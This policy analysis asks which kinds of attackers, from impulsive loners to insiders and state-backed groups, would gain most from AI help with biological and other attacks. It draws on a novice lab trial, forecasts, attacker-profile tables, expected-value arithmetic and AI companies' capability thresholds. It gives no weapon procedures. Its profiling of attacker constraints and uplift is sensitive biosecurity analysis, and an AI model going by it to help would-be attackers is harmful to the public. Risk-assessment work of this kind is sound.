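*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that novices are the wrong people to test, because AI will make experts dangerous first. The exercises partly support this view, but no published trial of similar size has tested experts with and without AI in a laboratory. METR also wants such trials, but warns that experts are harder to recruit and that success at original research is harder to define.

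Parry and colleagues asked forecasters what a repeat of the Active Site trial would find. After seeing the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. The forecasters had been too optimistic about AI in 2025 and may have overcorrected. When they considered a repeat in which 25% of the AI group and only 5% of the others finished, their median estimate of the risk of a very large outbreak roughly doubled, to 0.7%. It rose by much less than the fivefold difference in completion rates, presumably because they thought other obstacles would remain.

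### What no trial measures

Nobody in the Active Site trial wanted to hurt anyone, and no ethical trial could recruit people who did. The trial therefore cannot show how many people would attempt an attack if the work became easier, or whether those people would resemble its volunteers. Participants who took its reasoning test scored about 115 on average, compared with 100 for the general population, and the angry loner in Amodei's argument may be less able than the volunteers or much more determined.

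The volunteers also had help persisting. Active Site paid them by the hour, gave them a timetable and offered a bonus for completing the study, and on average they attended 37 of the 39 sessions. An attacker would have to keep going alone through repeated failures, perhaps for many months. But a patient attacker could continue past the study's eight weeks, and some volunteers might have finished with more time.

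The volunteers could practise openly in a shared laboratory, and they did not face the safeguards that an attacker using a commercial model would.

Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials from the first day, deliberately leaving out the work of acquiring materials and setting up a workplace. They also tested the tasks separately rather than as a complete project. Even the nine people who completed the core tasks therefore did not show that they could find and equip a workplace and do the whole job there. Neither the laboratory trials nor the planning exercises have measured how much AI would help with that, if at all.

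## Which attackers would gain most from AI help

The Active Site volunteers mainly lacked skill, but attackers often lack other things too. How much an attacker would gain from an AI assistant depends on what is holding them back, and the earlier cases suggest these obstacles differ a good deal between types of attacker.

| Actor class | Likely binding constraint | Supporting case | What advice could change | What advice could not change |
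|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive individuals | Intent that lasts | Lone attackers who used whatever weapon was to hand | Their mood, for better or worse | Their unwillingness to prepare for months |
| Patient unskilled individuals | Technical skill | The failed bombs at Columbine | Factual mistakes and poor plans | Lack of practice and materials |
| Small cells | Secrecy and practical judgement | The Sydney airliner plot | Dependence on a distant coach | Informants, tapped phones and talkative members |
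| Funded groups with some scientists | Hands-on skill and organisation | Aum Shinrikyo | Gaps in the scientists' knowledge | Missing material, and leaders who ignore bad news |
| Trained insiders | Intent | The 2001 anthrax letters, if the FBI is right about the sender | How much harm a willing insider could do | How rare the motive is |
| State-backed groups | The sponsor's restraint | Iran's armed allies | Reliance on the sponsor's experts | The sponsor's fear of retaliation |

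The evidence that lack of competence held attackers back is strongest for patient novices and funded groups. The Columbine bombing and Aum's biological attacks failed even though nobody stopped them. The evidence is weaker for small cells, because police usually arrested the members before anyone could see how capable they were. Impulsive attackers are hard to identify. Few of the lone actors in Schuurman and colleagues' sample acted on the spur of the moment, and someone who attacks with a kitchen knife may have been planning it for months.

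There is an argument about state-backed groups, but no failed plot to test it. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, points out that sponsors usually prefer limited, deniable attacks because they fear a direct confrontation with a stronger enemy. A sponsor might also hesitate to supply a group with advanced AI if the group could use it to develop abilities the sponsor did not want it to have. But a group that can download a capable model needs its sponsor's experts less, so the sponsor may lose some control over it.

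### A thousand novices or ten skilled people

The table leaves out how many people are in each class. Suppose that 1,000 novices each have a 0.01% chance of carrying out a very destructive attack without AI, and ten skilled people each have a 5% chance. We would expect 0.1 successful attacks from the novices and 0.5 from the skilled people. If AI makes each novice ten times as likely to succeed and doubles each skilled person's chance, it adds 0.9 expected attacks from the novices and 0.5 from the skilled people, so helping the novices does more harm in this invented example.

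That assumes all 1,000 novices see the work through. If only one in ten persists, the novices' gain falls to 0.09, and helping the skilled people does over five times as much harm. In general, the number of successes that AI adds in a group is

added successes = *N* × *s* × *p* × (*m* − 1)

where *N* is the number of people who want to attack, *s* is the share who persist, *p* is the chance of success without AI for someone who persists, and *m* is the factor by which AI multiplies that chance. The ranking can change several times under assumptions that all sound reasonable.

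| Assumption about the novices | Successes added among 1,000 novices | Successes added among ten skilled people |
|---|---|---|
| All persist, and AI multiplies their chance by 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| One in ten persists, and AI multiplies their chance by 10 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| One in ten persists, and AI raises their chance to 5% | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| All persist, and AI multiplies their chance by 1.42 | 0.04 | 0.5 |

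Raising the novices' chance to 5% matches Amodei's fear that AI will make an ordinary person as capable as an expert. The novices then gain more in total if at least about one in 100 of them persist. The figure of 1.42, the Active Site trial's best estimate for a typical laboratory task with mid-2025 models, gives the opposite answer.

A factor of 1.42 on each task could still have a large effect over a whole project. If an attack required seven such tasks in a row, and AI helped equally with each, the overall chance of success would rise almost twelvefold. The trial showed no sign of this compounding across its three core tasks, but too few people finished them to determine whether it occurs.

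The assumption that AI doubles a skilled person's chance has even less evidence behind it, because no comparable trial has tested experts. Novices also may not gain by the larger factor. Suppose instead that AI triples everyone's odds of success. A novice's chance rises from 0.01% to 0.03%, which adds 0.2 expected successes among 1,000 people. A skilled person's chance rises from 5% to about 14%, which adds almost 0.9 among ten people. Someone with a 50% chance would rise to 75%, the largest individual gain of the three.

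Sandberg and Nelson's model of biological attacks uses an S-shaped curve, in which a little extra ability does almost nothing for someone who is hopeless at the task or has already mastered it, but helps someone in between a lot. If the curve is roughly right, the individuals who gain most have some relevant training and a few serious gaps, like Aum's Seiichi Endo. Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5.1 fit this pattern, since general microbiologists nearly matched the specialists but less qualified science fellows struggled.

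Counting successes also ignores how many people each attack kills. If a skilled person's attack killed ten times as many people as a novice's, helping the skilled people would cause more deaths than helping the novices, even if every novice persisted and became ten times as likely to succeed.

Researchers can measure *m* at least roughly in trials. They know much less about *N* and *s*, because people who want to attack but give up early rarely leave a record. A tenfold error in either changes the novices' total tenfold, enough to reverse the ranking, so better laboratory trials alone will not settle the disagreement.

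### Whether unskilled attackers would persist

Amodei calls the problem of persistence the best objection to his argument. A biological attack could infect the attacker, has little appeal for someone with military-style fantasies, and is hard to aim at particular victims. Even with AI guiding every step, the work might take months, and most disturbed people may not have the patience.

He replies that this is "very flimsy protection to rely on." A disturbed person's motives can change for any reason or none, and the wish to kill as many people as possible only has to arise once in someone able to act on it. He adds that ideological terrorists often work patiently for a long time, as the September 11 hijackers did. That example is only partly relevant to loners, because the hijackers had al-Qaeda behind them. Kaczynski and Breivik are better evidence that someone can prepare alone for years,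 though they were unusual.

Amodei's description of the near-term danger concerns a narrower group than disturbed loners. In January 2026 he thought models without safeguards were probably approaching the point where they could help someone with a science or engineering degree, but not specifically a biology degree, make a biological weapon. Such people have already shown some patience by finishing a degree. Engineers were also heavily over-represented among the violent Islamists from Muslim countries whom Gambetta and Hertog studied. Even if ability and motive are negatively correlated among biologists, they may not be among the people AI would help next.

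CSIS is most concerned about cults and nihilistic individuals. Most terrorist groups have supporters they do not want to kill or alienate, so even a very violent group has reason to avoid a weapon it cannot control. Someone who hates society in general has no such reason. The FBI now has a category for "nihilistic violent extremists," who want to bring about society's collapse. This narrows down who the people in Amodei's argument might be, but it doesn't show how many of them would keep working after months of failure.

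Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. A disgruntled researcher with a doctorate in virology is much more likely to succeed than an untrained person who wants to cause harm, and AI could help with whatever that researcher still lacks. These were interviews for an article, not a survey, but they are consistent with the planning exercises, in which models generally helped experts and sometimes confused beginners.

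The attacker who gains most from AI may not be the one most likely to succeed with it. If a trained insider could already carry out an attack and only lacks the wish to, better advice changes little. If an insider already has a 60% chance of success, AI cannot even double it. The stronger reason to worry about skilled attackers using AI is that it might let them attempt something much worse than they could manage alone. Amodei shares this worry, so he and the experts differ mainly over which group of attackers deserves more attention.

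Batalis told Transformer that past attacks are too rare to show whether a lack of knowledge held people back. If it didn't, both sides may be overestimating what AI adds.

### Efficiency gains or a larger change

Some terrorism researchers doubt that AI will greatly increase any attacker's capabilities. They expect it to make propaganda, translation and research on targets faster and cheaper, without much changing how terrorists attack. They argue that terrorists prefer weapons and methods that are cheap, reliable and easy to get, and that fears about new weapons are based more on imagined scenarios than on actual cases. CSIS partly agrees, and notes that guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade.

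Yet CSIS also stresses that AI lets people with less training do work that once required experts. It expects lower-level attackers to become modestly more competent, but does not expect many more highly sophisticated attacks. Untrained people often fail because of stress, inexperience, poor tradecraft or bad logistics, and CSIS thinks AI cannot eliminate these problems. This argument is most convincing for stress. An assistant can help with logistics, and with some tradecraft if it doesn't refuse, but it cannot keep an attacker calm on the day or stop them from boasting to a friend.

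It is still unclear from public cases how large the increase is. Kempkey and colleagues cite a September 2025 review by David Wells, who found no public case in which generative AI had given terrorists something they would have struggled to get elsewhere. Juelich's interviews with former Boko Haram members have since suggested larger gains, though there are no chat logs to confirm them. CSIS mentions an Indian charge sheet alleging that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making a weapon. Even if true, this doesn't show how much ChatGPT helped beyond what the suspect learned from YouTube.

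Kempkey and colleagues expect more from AI than the sceptics do. They call a near-term rise in both attempted and successful attacks "a realistic possibility", which means roughly 40 to 50% on the British intelligence scale they use. They think both increases will become likely as AI agents improve. They consider a rise in severity unlikely in the near term, because an attacker still has to get materials, build something and use it without being noticed. They judge only whether attempts, successes and severity will rise, not by how much, and they assume that such attackers will get access to sufficiently capable AI.

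They observe that bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks, and take this as evidence that physical barriers matter. This is good evidence that information alone is not enough, but they recognise that it is weaker evidence about AI because AI, unlike a manual, can answer questions.

Kempkey and colleagues also argue that people learn skills in war zones that they can't learn from software, such as how to use a weapon while an enemy is trying to stop them. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn more, though the attacks had already multiplied before those reports appeared. The skills spread through war zones have so far come from people, and Kempkey and colleagues think fighters with this experience could gain most from adding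 AI. This would favour insurgent groups and small cells that include a veteran over isolated beginners.

Even if AI only saved attackers time, more of them could finish their projects because fewer would give up along the way. Suppose a project takes a year and one in ten of the remaining participants gives up each month. About 28% will finish. If AI halves the time without making anyone more skilled, about 53% will finish, nearly twice as many.

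The other factor is the number of attacks. CSIS points out that small improvements matter when a capable group already attacks often. Suppose an insurgent group mounts 200 attacks a year, 60% of them succeed, and each success kills three people. Raising the success rate to 65% would kill another 30 people a year. None of those attacks would be sophisticated or look like a turning point, so an analyst who watched only for new kinds of weapon would miss the change.

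### Whether easier methods create new intent

So far the number of people who want to attack has been treated as fixed, but easier methods might increase it. They could renew the interest of people who had given up on an attack as impractical, or lead people to want to attack who never had before. There is much better evidence for the first effect.

Some plotters in Binder's data gave up on an unconventional weapon and then planned a conventional attack. If AI had made the original method easier, some of them might have stayed with it. Because they already wanted to kill, there would be more attempts with more destructive weapons even if the number of extremists stayed the same.

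Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, comes closer to the idea that making attacks easier can create the intent to commit them. Brian Fishman used to lead Facebook's work against terrorist groups. He now helps run a company that sells safety tools to AI developers, and he discloses this commercial interest. He argues that AI makes it easier for "relatively uncommitted people" to build things, and that the same will be true of committing violence. He expects small groups to use simple autonomous weapons for targeted attacks from a distance, probably within a few years, and thinks this deserves attention alongside the rarer catastrophic attack.

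Being able to attack from a distance could matter more for intent than for skill. Few of the lone attackers in Cengiz and Karademir's data escaped, so anyone planning such an attack today has to accept a high risk of death or prison. A method that let attackers stay far away would remove much of that deterrent and might appeal to people who are angry but not prepared to give up their lives.

However, few people carry out attacks even where doing so is easy. Most American adults can legally buy a gun, and almost anyone who drives could drive into a crowd, yet START counts only about 1,000 incidents of terrorism and targeted violence a year in a country of some 340 million people. Something other than a lack of skill keeps the rest from attacking. This is less reassuring for a weapon that could kill thousands, because even a few extra attackers would matter.

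A change in intent could easily outweigh the direct effect of the help. In the example with 1,000 persistent novices, AI raises each one's chance to 0.1% and adds 0.9 successes. If the easier method also draws in 1,000 more people with the same chance, that adds another 1.0. No laboratory trial would detect this effect, because a trial begins with people who have already agreed to do the work.

AI could also reduce the number of attackers. A chatbot may talk someone out of an attack, and people who know that a company could report them may be less willing to ask for help. Nobody has published a good estimate of either effect.

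### AI agents that do the work

All the comparisons so far treat AI as an adviser to a person who does everything else. An AI agent can carry out tasks itself, such as searching for information, writing software, dealing with suppliers or controlling equipment, so it could ease constraints that advice barely affects.

Patience is the clearest example of something an AI agent could supply that an AI adviser can't. An adviser can save people time, but they still have to do the work day after day. An agent can keep working while its user sleeps or loses interest. If agents could do most of the preparation, an attacker might need firm intent only at the beginning and the end. Impulsive individuals, who gain least from advice, could then gain a great deal, though they would also have time to change their minds before the agent finished.

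AI agents could also make up for a lack of organisation. A lone attacker could give them work that would otherwise need a staff, and a group could operate with fewer members, leaving fewer people who might inform on it.

If an attacker used an AI agent, fewer people would know about the plot, but the AI company, suppliers and laboratories could all have records of what the agent did. A company that monitors its agents would see far more of a plot than one that sees only a few questions. Someone running a downloaded model would avoid the company's monitoring but not the suppliers'.

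Hands-on skill and access are likely to remain obstacles for longer. Kempkey and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems designed chemical procedures and ran them on robotic equipment. In early 2026, however, Transformer reported that bioengineering still involved too many complicated steps for robotic laboratories to automate fully. Kempkey and colleagues judge that AI agents are weakest at the last stage, using a weapon in the real world, and cannot by themselves get past physical security or suppliers' checks on customers. These barriers protect the public even from an attacker with unlimited good advice.

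Computer attacks have no such physical stage, so AI agents have already affected them more. Amodei notes that AI has led large-scale cyberattacks, including for state-sponsored espionage. He worries about them less than about biology because they are much less likely to kill people and defenders may be able to keep up.

How much an agent helps also depends on how reliably it works without supervision. If a project has 50 steps and an agent completes each one correctly 95% of the time, it will complete all 50 without an error about 8% of the time. At 99% reliability, the figure is 61%. An expert could notice and correct many errors, while a novice might not see them until the end. Agents that make occasional mistakes would therefore favour skilled users, while very reliable ones would help less skilled users most. A modest improvement in the technology could shift the advantage from one group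 to the other quite quickly.

### The attackers in AI companies' safety frameworks

AI companies have to decide which of these people to plan for. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger protections, and most of the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons describe the kind of user the model could help. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company does not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks.

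| Company and date | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-funded team that would otherwise need a world-leading specialist |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Experts developing a new threat, or a model that can do all the work itself |
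| Google, April 2026 | People or groups with low to medium resources, causing significant harm | People or groups with low to medium resources, causing severe harm |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the most detail about skilled attackers. It describes a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from leading programmes, but none of the few hundred people in the world who could design a new weapon. AI would cross the threshold if it could replace such a specialist. This team closely resembles the funded groups with some scientists, though Aum had weaker scientists and al-Qaeda had far less money for its biological programme.

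OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for these weapons. The lowest tier covers minor help to experts, and the middle tier covers meaningful help that lets novices make known weapons. The highest tier includes models that can complete the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention, so OpenAI already treats a capable agent as a separate danger. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) discusses skill less and classifies attackers by resources. Google expects attackers with low to medium resources to gain most, and considers them unlikely to be able to steal a model.

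The thresholds also use different baselines. OpenAI compares novices using AI with novices using the tools of 2021, while Google compares novices using AI with people who have no generative AI. For its higher threshold, Anthropic suggests comparing a team with one that has only the best models of 2023. The same model could therefore meet one company's threshold but not another's, even if the companies agreed about what it could do.

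The companies' concerns have broadened. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was worried about "novice uplift" for people with limited scientific knowledge. In March 2025, Anthropic had added a threshold for help to moderately resourced state programmes, according to the version history published by Anthropic (2026). Anthropic's current threshold for new weapons instead describes a well-funded team, and the company revised the wording again in May 2026. States now appear mainly in its threshold for AI that automates research, where it recommends protection even against users backed by the most powerful governments. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026.

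None of the three frameworks has a separate threshold for trained laboratory insiders. By insider misuse, Google means misuse by people inside the company, and it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient for now. Anthropic's insider rules also concern its own staff, including its chief executive. A scientist who wanted help with a known weapon would still face the protections companies introduce because of novices, since those apply to most users. But Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters. Safety then depends partly on vetting those users, and spotting a rare attacker among them is difficult, as it is for laboratories.

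At the other end of the scale, the thresholds leave out people with no technical background, including many of the loners in Amodei's argument. This is reasonable if such people gain little until AI can do most of the work, but a company would then need to notice when its AI agents had reached that point.

OpenAI's risk categories also leave out attackers who use guns, vehicles and ordinary bombs, even though OpenAI counts an incident with more than 50 deaths as severe harm and the lorry attack in Nice killed more people than that. Leaving out drivers and gunmen makes little difference, because they need hardly any advice. Leaving out bombers matters more, because many of them have failed for lack of skill. To keep models from helping bombers, companies rely on their ordinary usage rules and on the models' refusals, which do not always hold.
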